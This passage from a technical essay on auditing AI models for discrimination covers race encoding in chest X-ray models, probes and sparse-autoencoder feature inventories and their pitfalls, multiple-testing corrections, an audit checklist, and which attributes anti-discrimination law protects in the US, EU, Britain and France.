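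White-box access is worth the effort when an output test has found a difference that nobody can explain, as with the college names. It may also help with the pipeline's main weakness, which is its reliance on the proposing model's guesses. Arcuschin and colleagues designed the pipeline to accept concepts from other sources, so an auditor with access could replace those guesses with descriptions of the features that most affect the decision.

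## Chest X-rays: when an encoded attribute is used and when it is not

An auditor can easily run a paired test on race with a résumé by changing the name, but nobody knows what to change in a chest X-ray to make it look like one from a patient of another race. To check whether a diagnostic model treats patients differently by race, researchers have to compare its errors across groups of real patients or examine its activations. Many have done both on the same two public collections, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, which makes X-rays a good case for separating what a model encodes from what it uses.

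### Race in the images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists mostly believed nobody could do. On X-rays from hospitals that had contributed no training data, the models reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, where random guessing gets 0.5.

The researchers couldn't work out how the models predicted race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and age, sex, diagnoses and build together reached at most 0.65. Dimming the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, hardly affected the models' performance, and one ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole. The models could still predict race from filtered images that the radiologists on the team no longer recognized as X-rays.

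In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), three radiologists with over ten years of experience tried to tell sex, age and race from 480 X-rays, and a simple classifier on a model's activations did better. The result doesn't extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that race predictions from ultrasound videos of the heart were less accurate, transferred poorly between hospitals and seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups.

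Earlier studies had already found that X-ray models wrongly classify Black patients as healthy more often than White patients. Gichoya and colleagues wanted to know how a model could do this without being told a patient's race. They chose race as the attribute to look for, and the surprising result was that the images contained it.

In their main experiments, Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict race, so the results reveal little about diagnosis. A high score shows that X-rays contain information about race, but a model trained to find pneumonia might not use it. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they established no new disparities. But they combined their result with the earlier studies and concluded that models appear to use race in ways that lead to different outcomes for different groups.

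### Retraining the last layer

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the study, includes a more relevant experiment that the published version doesn't list. The researchers took a model trained to detect disease and froze everything except its last layer, which turns the final activations into diagnoses. They replaced that layer with a new one and trained it to predict race, which amounts to probing the final activations. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 for Asian, 0.84 for White and 0.86 for Black patients. Banerjee and colleagues took this as a sign that diagnostic models probably pick up cues about race and use them in their decisions.

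Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) dispute the second half of that conclusion in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. To see why, suppose a model's final activations are just two numbers, one that tracks fluid around the lungs and one that differs between Black and White patients. Model A diagnoses from the first number alone. Model B also gives some weight to the second, so a Black patient must have more fluid than a White patient to be diagnosed. A new last layer can predict race from the second number equally well in both models, although only Model B's diagnoses depend on race.

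Glocker and colleagues ran the test on four frozen networks to find out what a high score means. Two of the networks had never been trained on an X-ray. The table gives the AUROC for race on CheXpert.

| What the frozen network had learned from | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
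| Nothing (random weights) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The network trained on photographs can't have learned to use race to diagnose patients, yet it scored about as high as the diagnostic model. Most of the score therefore reflects information in the X-rays themselves, and almost any network will preserve enough of it for a new layer to predict race.

### Looking for use and for harm

Glocker and colleagues then compared the diagnostic model's errors across racial groups, using a cutoff at which it wrongly declared 20% of all patients with a recorded finding to have none. For Black patients the rate was about 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR. When the researchers resampled the test data so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, the rates for all groups came close to 20%. The gap came mostly from differences between the groups of patients, and the model needn't have used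 race. In a hospital, where patients aren't resampled, the model would still wrongly clear Black patients more often.

After resampling, the model was still worse at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients on CheXpert. This is evidence of harm, and it came from comparing the model's outputs.

It is less clear whether the model used race to produce that gap. Glocker and colleagues trained a second network to predict disease, sex and race at once. It diagnosed disease no better than the original, which suggests that race doesn't help with diagnosis. The original had not captured all the information about race in the X-rays, so it had room to improve if that information helped. The second network predicted race much better than the frozen test could from the original, by about 0.17 in AUROC.

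The researchers also used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the activations along the few directions in which they varied most. The plots showed no obvious pattern by race in the original model. In the second network, race and disease varied along different directions. The researchers found no strong evidence that the models used race, but their statistical tests did find an association between being Black and the model's output for effusion. Errors in the training diagnoses could be one cause of the remaining gap, and resampling can't correct them.

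The plots are the weakest part of this evidence because they show only the few directions along which the activations vary most, and a diagnosis can depend on others. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) includes similar plots for six models built like CLIP, which learn by matching X-rays with radiology reports. Those plots also showed no pattern by sex, age or race, but a small neural network could predict sex from the same activations with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.97, and race with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80.

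Sourget and colleagues found the clearest accuracy gaps between age groups, while sex and race made less difference. They also tested whether accuracy depended on a patient with a collapsed lung already having a chest drain, a common treatment that few fairness audits would list as an attribute. Five of the six models detected collapsed lungs better in the images with drains. A model that relies on the drain will tend to miss the patients who still need one. The comparison can't prove that the models rely on drains, since the two groups contain different patients and a lung that needs a drain may be easier to recognize as collapsed.

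### Errors in the training labels

An encoded attribute can become harmful when the training labels are wrong more often for one group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain this with a standard rule of probability. For an image $x$ and groups $a$,

$$P(\text{ill} \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(\text{ill} \mid x, a)\, P(a \mid x)$$

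where "ill" means what the training records say. Suppose 60% of the patients whose X-rays look a certain way really are ill, and a model diagnoses anyone whose risk it puts above 50%. If doctors missed a quarter of the ill women, the records will show 60% for men and 45% for women. A model that can tell women from men learns both figures and diagnoses only the men. If half the patients are women and the model can't tell them apart from men, it learns the average of 52.5% and diagnoses everyone.

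Jones and colleagues tested this on 11 combinations of an image collection and an attribute. The AUROC for reading the attribute ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. In each case they relabeled a random quarter of one group's ill patients as healthy, trained separate models on the altered and original labels, and tested both on the original labels. Where the AUROC was below 0.9, neither group's accuracy fell significantly. As the attribute became easier to read, accuracy fell further for the mislabeled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

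They also ran the frozen-model test on every model. The score rose with how readable the attribute was in the images when models were trained on biased labels, but there was no significant relationship when they were trained on the original labels. The frozen test can therefore be informative when researchers compare models that differ only in their labels, though a hospital rarely has two such models.

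An ordinary audit of outputs may also fail to detect this harm. If a hospital's doctors missed illness in women in the past, its test data will probably contain the same mistakes, and the audit will count the model's repetition of them as correct. Jones and colleagues could measure the harm only because they had introduced the errors themselves and kept the original labels for testing.

### Does stronger encoding go with larger gaps?

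Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the settings and the method for reducing bias. For each model, they measured how well a new last layer could predict a patient attribute from the model's features, and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The five correlations they highlight range from 0.59, for sex and missed collapsed lungs, to 0.82, for age and wrongly reporting no disease.

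A correlation like this could arise if some training settings increased both encoding and unequal errors. Methods that change how the model learns provide better evidence. The standard models' rate of missing an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Removing the attribute from the activations during training could close this gap with similar overall accuracy, as could giving more weight to the group with the worst results. But when the fairer models predicted that an X-ray showed nothing wrong, the reliability of their stated probabilities varied more across groups.

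Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found no such relationship between how strongly a classifier encoded race and how large its gaps were. They froze a large X-ray model and trained diagnostic classifiers on different sets of its layers. The classifier that used only early layers encoded race most weakly, at about 0.87, yet had the largest gaps. A classifier that used layers from throughout the network encoded race at about 0.94 and also had large gaps.

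Yang and colleagues compared missed diagnoses at a cutoff, while Gupta and colleagues compared AUROC on test data balanced in much the same way as Glocker's. Together, the two studies suggest that strong encoding is a reason to compare errors between groups but can't replace that comparison.

### Fairness at other hospitals

A model that is fair where it was trained may not be fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested their models on X-rays from other hospitals, for 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute. In five combinations, the models that were fairer at the original hospital were less fair at the others. In three more, there was a weak positive correlation between fairness at the original hospital and fairness at the others. One model trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared women and men at about the same rate on CheXpert X-rays, but on MIMIC-CXR X-rays the rate was 3.2 percentage points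 higher for women than for men.

Reading the activations did help with choosing a model, because it predicted something about unequal treatment that testing outputs at the original hospital did not. The 2023 preprint of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, compares ways to choose a model using only data from the original hospital, then checks the choice in 42 settings elsewhere. On average, the model that encoded the attribute least had smaller gaps between patient groups in those settings than the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Because this result is an average, each new hospital still has to compare the errors on its own patients.

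### Removing the attribute

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested use directly by removing 24 attributes, one at a time, from the activations of six models that look for ten X-ray findings. For each attribute $a$ they fitted a linear regression that predicts the activations $X$ from $a$, subtracted the predicted part $\hat{X}_a$, and retrained the diagnostic classifier on what was left. The model's dependence on the attribute is the drop in accuracy:

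$$D_a = \mathrm{AUROC}(X) - \mathrm{AUROC}(X - \hat{X}_a)$$

| Attribute | How well a probe reads it (AUROC) | Average drop after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The model's diagnoses depended most on heart failure and hardly at all on sex, even though sex was the easiest attribute to read from its internal features. The dependence on heart failure is not alarming, because the condition often shows on an X-ray as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. How strongly an attribute was associated with a finding in the hospital's records explained about half of the variation in how much the diagnoses depended on it. An auditor could therefore use the records to guess which attributes a model relies on before looking inside it.

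Accuracy still differed by race. On each finding, the best and worst of four racial groups differed by an average of 0.071 in AUROC, and removing race reduced this only to 0.070. Removing race features also left most of the gaps in the clinical-notes study. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups in how common each finding is and how it looks, and partly to noise in the smaller groups. Averaged over all findings, the four groups' scores were nearly equal, at 0.752 to 0.767.

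The method is a limited test of whether the classifier uses an attribute. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so it could make up for the lost attribute with other information. They also removed only the information a linear method can detect, and a small neural network could still predict race afterward with an AUROC of 0.91.

Erasure had a clearer effect in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026). Askari and Golnari erased sex, race and age together from the activations of two models on CheXpert, retrained small neural networks to make the diagnoses, and measured how often the networks declared sick patients healthy. The table shows how many percentage points higher that rate was than in a reference group, which is patients aged 60 to 80 for the first two rows and White patients for the third.

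| Group | BiomedCLIP before | After | RAD-DINO before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The improvement for patients under 40 appeared in all three repetitions with BiomedCLIP. The change for Black patients was too uncertain to count as an improvement. The drawbacks of erasure were a drop of 0.01 to 0.02 in overall AUROC and, with BiomedCLIP, a shift for patients over 80 from a slightly lower rate than the reference group to a slightly higher one.

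Askari and Golnari also studied privacy by testing whether an attacker could tell that a patient's X-rays were in the training data. On CheXpert, this risk was unrelated to how strongly a model encoded a patient's demographics, and erasing the demographic information didn't reduce it. This result has no bearing on whether the diagnoses are fair.

Kim and colleagues had also removed age, together with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, and the gaps between age groups didn't shrink. Their result may differ from Askari and Golnari's because they looked for a change in AUROC gaps, while Askari and Golnari counted missed patients. If a model lowers the disease score of every patient under 40 by the same amount, the order of those patients stays the same, so the AUROC within the group doesn't change. But more of the sick ones fall below the cutoff and go home undiagnosed. The two studies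 also used different data and classifiers, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Either way, an auditor who erases an attribute should count the missed diagnoses at the cutoff the hospital uses.

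## False alarms and missed features

A probe for race worked on an X-ray model, but it also worked on a network with random weights, so its success revealed little about how the model makes its diagnoses. A feature inventory can mislead an auditor in the same way, by listing an attribute that plays no part in the model's decisions. It can also omit an attribute that affects them.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

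A probe is itself a small model, and it can learn things the large model never represented. Suppose an auditor trains one to read race from mortgage applications that use only 30 names, half typically Black and half typically White. The probe can do very well by memorizing which group each name belongs to. Testing it on new applications won't reveal this if they use the same 30 names.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. The auditor gives each of the 30 names a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and compares:

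$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on race} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

If the probe is 98% accurate on race and 95% accurate on the random labels, its selectivity (the difference between the two) is only 3 points, and memorization could explain most of its success. In tests on parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective. That is a good reason for auditors to use linear probes.

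Shuffling labels can also rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict from a model's activations whether it will succeed. The probes might have relied only on how far along the model was in its reasoning, so the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes on them. The original probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the model. An auditor could likewise shuffle religion labels among applicants from the same postcode. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels does just as well, the original may be detecting only the postcode.

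*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for giving each word one fixed label. In the real task, a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, so memorizing works better on the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one, so the control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the attribute is absent, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it only as a sign that one can't tell what the probe has exploited. The auditor in the mortgage example could check for memorization more directly by testing the probe on names it has never seen.

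### Readable features in random models

A dictionary can produce sensible-looking features from a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the open Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each dictionary, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted where the features fired. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced every token with new random noise each time it appeared.

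The text itself may explain this. A word such as "mosque" is rare and has a clear meaning, and a network with random weights may preserve enough information about the word for a dictionary to build a feature around it. The inventory would then include a mosque feature even though the network has learned nothing about Muslims.

Heap and colleagues found one difference between random and trained models. Features of random models mostly fired on one or a few tokens, even in later layers, while the later layers of trained models had features that fired on a wider range of words. A feature that fires on "mosque", "Ramadan" and "my imam" is therefore better evidence that a model represents Muslims than one that fires on "mosque" alone. The researchers also recommend routinely comparing the model with a randomized copy.

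A high score for feature descriptions doesn't show that the dictionary learned much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of their dictionaries at or near random values throughout training. The descriptions of the resulting features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. A high average score is therefore not enough reason for an auditor to rely on an inventory.

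### Descriptions that fit only some activations

A feature's description can fail on a new kind of text, as when a feature labeled "vehicle repairs" fired on text about heart surgery. Some features also change meaning from one passage to the next. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of Gemma 2 that fire on more than 10% of tokens. One pair of these features seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

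The researchers steered the model with such pairs and asked a language model to judge which feature of the pair each result resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages. No single description would fit these features, so an auditor should be suspicious of any feature that fires this often.

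Other descriptions are right about when a unit fires but leave out what it does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John", both for the Gospel writer and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

Auditors can fix both problems by using the documents under audit to rewrite the descriptions, as Ahsan and Wallace did, and by listing the words that each unit makes more likely.

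### The topic and the person

A feature for Islam may respond to letters about Islam rather than letters written by Muslims. A probe's labels can cause the same problem. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) trained classifiers for identity groups on eight datasets. The labels in one dataset cover every group that a text mentions, while those in two others cover only the groups that a text attacks. Classifiers for some groups scored well on one dataset and much worse on another, and the researchers suspect this is partly because the labeling rules differ.

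A probe trained on attacks on Muslims could respond to a loan applicant who describes being harassed as a Muslim, but miss a Muslim who writes only about a car. To find out what the probe detects, the auditor needs letters from Muslims and non-Muslims, with and without a mention of Islam. A non-Muslim caterer who wants a loan to serve weddings at a mosque would be a good test case. The auditor must know each writer's religion to run this check, and banks often don't have that data.

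A topic feature can still lead to discrimination. If the model marks down any letter that mentions a mosque, a caterer who mentions one is marked down too, but Muslims will probably be affected more often. The auditor should describe the finding as a penalty on mentioning mosques and separately measure who is affected.

### Testing 16,384 features

Even with perfect descriptions, testing a large inventory produces many false alarms by luck. Take a dictionary of 16,384 features, 50 of which really are related to a lender's decisions. The auditor tests each feature at the usual 5% threshold, with enough applications to detect each real relationship 80% of the time. The expected numbers of hits are

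$$0.05 \times 16{,}334 \approx 817 \text{ false} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.80 \times 50 = 40 \text{ true}$$

so fewer than 5% of the hits are real (40 of 857).

The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003. This eliminates nearly all the false hits, but also most of the true ones. If the auditor would detect a relationship 80% of the time at the 5% threshold, its estimate lies on average 2.8 standard errors from zero. The 5% threshold requires 1.96 standard errors and the corrected one requires 4.67, so with the correction the auditor would detect the same relationship only about 3% of the time.

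| Threshold | True hits | False hits | Real relationships missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 817 | 10 |
| 0.00003 | 4 | 0.5 | 46 |
| 0.000003 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 48 |

The threshold in the middle row allows about one false hit in ten, and the auditor still misses 46 of the 50 real relationships. More data helps much more than a looser threshold. With 3.9 times as many applications, the auditor would detect 80% of the real relationships even at the strictest threshold. Getting that many is easy for an auditor who can run the model on new applications, but not for a regulator who has only a fixed set of past decisions.

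The auditor can also run fewer tests by first shortlisting 20 features, as HypotheSAEs does, which raises the threshold to 0.0025. If the sample held out for these tests is as large as the original one in this example, a real relationship on the shortlist has a 41% chance of passing instead of 3%.

Corrections for multiple testing guard only against chance findings. A feature that tracks income will pass any threshold with enough data, because refusals depend on income. False alarms do fairly little harm if every hit goes on to a paired test. Missed attributes are harder to deal with because nothing prompts the auditor to look again.

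### Why an attribute can be missing

#### Dictionaries that differ by chance

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and the same text, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if the other dictionary had one pointing in nearly the same direction. Only 30% were shared in dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in dictionaries for a much smaller model. When they compared nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the others. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations. An auditor could therefore find a feature for caregivers in one dictionary but not in another trained on the same model and text.

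The missing features may matter less than these figures suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that a feature in one had, on average, a 75% chance of reappearing in another. Features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. But they fired less than half as often as the stable ones, so a dictionary may be more likely to miss an attribute that ordinary text seldom mentions, such as a small religion.

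Combining several dictionaries reduces the chance of missing a feature. If a feature has a 30% chance of appearing in each dictionary, the chance that at least one of five contains it is 83% ($1 - 0.7^5$). At 5% per dictionary, the chance is only 23%. Gerasimov and colleagues combined features from several runs and kept the most stable ones, which gave them a more reproducible dictionary of about the same quality. An auditor looking for overlooked attributes should also keep the unstable ones, although this means running more tests.

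Training on more text also makes the list more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs with one on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the features closely matched the large run's, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet even the smallest run reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the large one, so good reconstruction doesn't mean another run would produce the same list.

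#### Features absorbed into others

A general feature can fail to fire when a more specific one fires instead, which researchers call absorption. Suppose a text mentions a Baptist pastor. The dictionary could use one feature for "Christian" and another for "Baptist", but a single "Baptist" feature that includes the Christian direction incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, so the "Christian" feature doesn't fire.

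*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) tracked a feature for text beginning with the letter "a" across dictionaries of different sizes. The table shows how often it fired on text beginning with each of four pairs of letters.

| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
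| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The medium-sized dictionary had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", which covered most of those cases instead. The largest dictionary had room for both the general and the specific features. The dip also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more features per text.

In a lending audit, a "caring for a relative" feature might not activate on letters about dementia or a disabled child. Its correlation with refusals would then look too weak to pursue. Testing groups of related features together would help. If the feature is shortlisted anyway, labeling the letters afresh solves the problem.

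#### Attributes spread over many features

Some attributes may have no feature of their own, which is one possible reason the mortgage study found none for race. If the auditor can name the attribute, a probe or the average difference between matched inputs can combine many small traces of it. For an attribute nobody has named, the auditor can only look for groups of features that fire together and correlate with refusals, and there is little evidence on how well that works.

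#### Small dictionaries and rare attributes

Dictionaries tend to find common concepts first. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four kinds of dictionary on them. All four reproduced the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones.

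Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a related result. Suppose every activation is a sum of a few basic features, and feature $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of the texts, with the most common features numbered first. Under some further assumptions, a good dictionary of size $m$ recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. A larger dictionary leaves fewer features in the sum on the right, so it can recover rarer ones. The shares are those in the text used to train the dictionary. Caring for a parent is much more common in loan letters than in ordinary web text, so an auditor should train the dictionary partly on the kind of document under audit.

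### What a clean inventory can certify

A search may miss an attribute that the model penalizes because the attribute is absent from the dictionary, badly described, or too weakly related to the model's decisions to pass the test. If the dictionary contains such an attribute 70% of the time, the description identifies it 70% of the time, and the test has 80% power, the search finds only 39% of these attributes ($0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.8$). An auditor who thought there was a 50% chance that the model penalizes some unlisted attribute should then lower that estimate only to 38% after a search that finds nothing.

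These figures are invented, but an auditor could measure the real rate by planting biases, as Arcuschin and colleagues did for their black-box pipeline. A colleague would secretly train the model to penalize 20 attributes, and the auditor would count how many the inventory search finds. If it finds 18, its failure to find other biases is decent evidence against ones of similar kind and strength. It is much weaker evidence against biases involving attributes that are rarer or more spread out than the planted ones, and an auditor cannot certify from any inventory that a model is free of discrimination.

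### Neurons or dictionary features

Whether neurons are readable matters to auditors, because neurons don't depend on how somebody trained a dictionary. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, an automated project that he started at OpenAI had rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

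Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that expand to detect related patterns during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes. inneratom-ai plans a labeling study to test the figure. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the findings apply to models with unpublished designs, though some of the findings probably do.

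Shone and Dunlap support the case for neurons by looking at what each one contributes to the output, and they found that this contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in models by fine-tuning, which is close to the planted test that a fairness inventory needs.

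The theory of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg favors dictionaries instead. They prove that if activations are sums of a few basic features in sufficiently varied combinations, these features are essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features for some texts. Dictionaries would then differ mostly because they are too small or too sparse. As evidence, about 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Paulo and Belrose, however, conclude from their own results that a dictionary is just one useful way of dividing up the activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested their theory on two text-embedding models, not on the internal activations of a chatbot, so the disagreement remains open.

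For auditors, the main advantage of a neuron catalog is that everyone who examines the same model tests the same units. It also has no reconstruction step that could lose information. But the descriptions can still be wrong, an attribute can still be spread over many neurons, and there are more units to test. By inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model uses about 286,000 neurons per token, or 21.5% of the total, which implies about 1.3 million neurons. Testing them all would require about 5.1 times as much data as a single test, compared with 3.9 times for 16,384 features. The additional tests are therefore practical, and getting reliable descriptions is the bigger problem.

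### Internal bias and biased behavior

A correctly identified association inside a model may still be a poor guide to how the model treats people. In 2021 Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared internal and external measures of bias across hundreds of trained models. The internal measures covered associations in word embeddings, such as whether words for men lie closer to words for careers than words for women do. The external measures covered bias in applications built on those embeddings, such as hate speech detection. The researchers found no correlation between the two that held across tasks and languages. In 2022 Yang Trista Cao and colleagues compared internal and external measures for 19 newer language models, and again the two didn't reliably agree.

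Probes may measure bias better than word associations do. In 2022, Hadas Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Yonatan Belinkov reduced gender bias on two tasks by changing how they fine-tuned the models, then measured how easily a probe could extract gender. The probe results tracked the improvement better than a standard association measure did, and they showed that some of the fixes were superficial.

The later evidence from X-ray diagnosis, hiring and stereotype tests is mixed. An auditor can therefore use an internal measure to help decide what to test first, but can't reliably predict from it how large a gap in outcomes will be, or even whom the gap will favor.

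### The order of checks

A finding should pass the following checks before anyone calls it bias. An auditor who has named the attribute and can edit it in the inputs may skip to the paired test, which doesn't depend on the feature tracking that attribute accurately. The earlier checks matter more when there are too many candidates to test or when nobody can edit the attribute, as in X-rays.

1. Read passages from the audited documents on which the feature fires weakly, moderately and strongly, and rewrite its description to fit them.
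2. Check whether it follows the person or only the topic, using writers whose attribute is on record.
3. Look for the same concept in a second dictionary or among the neurons, and compare the feature with those of a randomized copy of the model. For a probe, run a control task and test it on unfamiliar names or wording.
4. Label fresh applications from the description and test whether the decisions differ, correcting for the number of candidates.
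5. Run a paired test that changes only this attribute, using the prompt that the employer or lender actually uses.
6. Steer the feature within its natural range and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length. This tests whether the model's representation of the attribute affects the decision.
7. Compare outcomes for real people with and without the attribute, and find out whether a legitimate difference, such as income or experience, explains the gap.

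## Which attributes the law protects: health, family status, religion and region

A finding can pass all seven checks and still describe lawful discrimination, because the law protects different attributes in different settings. For example, penalizing parents may be illegal in a landlord's software but legal in an employer's.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Most of these laws forbid two kinds of conduct. *Direct discrimination*, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected ground. In 1966 the aerospace company Martin Marietta turned down Ida Phillips for a job because she had preschool children, although it employed men who did. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that the law doesn't allow one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers.

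*Indirect discrimination*, or disparate impact, means applying the same rule to everyone when it harms a protected group more than others and there is no good enough reason for it. The leading US case, also from 1971, is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel summarizes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with doing the job well, and both had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees. The company lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

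In 1991 Congress confirmed this kind of liability in Title VII, the main US law on job discrimination. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would cause less disparity. European courts similarly ask whether the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

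The invented hiring model penalized a year spent caring for a sick parent. Title VII doesn't list carers as a protected group, so the penalty isn't direct discrimination under that law. But 16% of the women had a care year, compared with 4% of the men, so a woman could claim that the penalty discriminates indirectly by sex. In the US her claim would be weak, because the model's overall invitation rates passed the four-fifths rule.

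### Four attributes in four legal systems

| Attribute | US federal law | EU directives | Great Britain (Equality Act 2010) | France (act of 27 May 2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Disability in hiring, housing and services; genetic information in hiring and health insurance | Disability in hiring | Disability in hiring, housing and services | State of health, disability, genetic characteristics |
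| Family status | Pregnancy in hiring; children at home in housing; marital status in credit | Pregnancy and maternity in hiring and services | Pregnancy and maternity; marriage in hiring only | Family situation, pregnancy |
| Religion | Hiring, housing and credit | Hiring | Hiring, housing and services | Religion, real or supposed |
| Region | Only as a sign of race or national origin | Only as a sign of racial or ethnic origin | Only as a sign of race | Place of residence |

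The French act applies its whole list of protected grounds to work as well as to goods and services. US and EU law protect different grounds in different settings, which causes most of the gaps.

#### Illness that is not a disability

Suppose a job applicant explains a four-month gap in her résumé by saying she had pneumonia, from which she has fully recovered. In France the employer can't discriminate against her because of her state of health. In Great Britain the Equality Act doesn't protect her, because a disability must have lasted, or be likely to last, at least 12 months (cancer, HIV and multiple sclerosis count from diagnosis). EU law doesn't protect her either. In the 2006 case of Sonia Chacón Navas, a Spanish worker dismissed during a long sick leave, the Court of Justice ruled that sickness as such is not a disability. In 2013 it accepted that an illness can become a disability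 if it limits a person over the long term.

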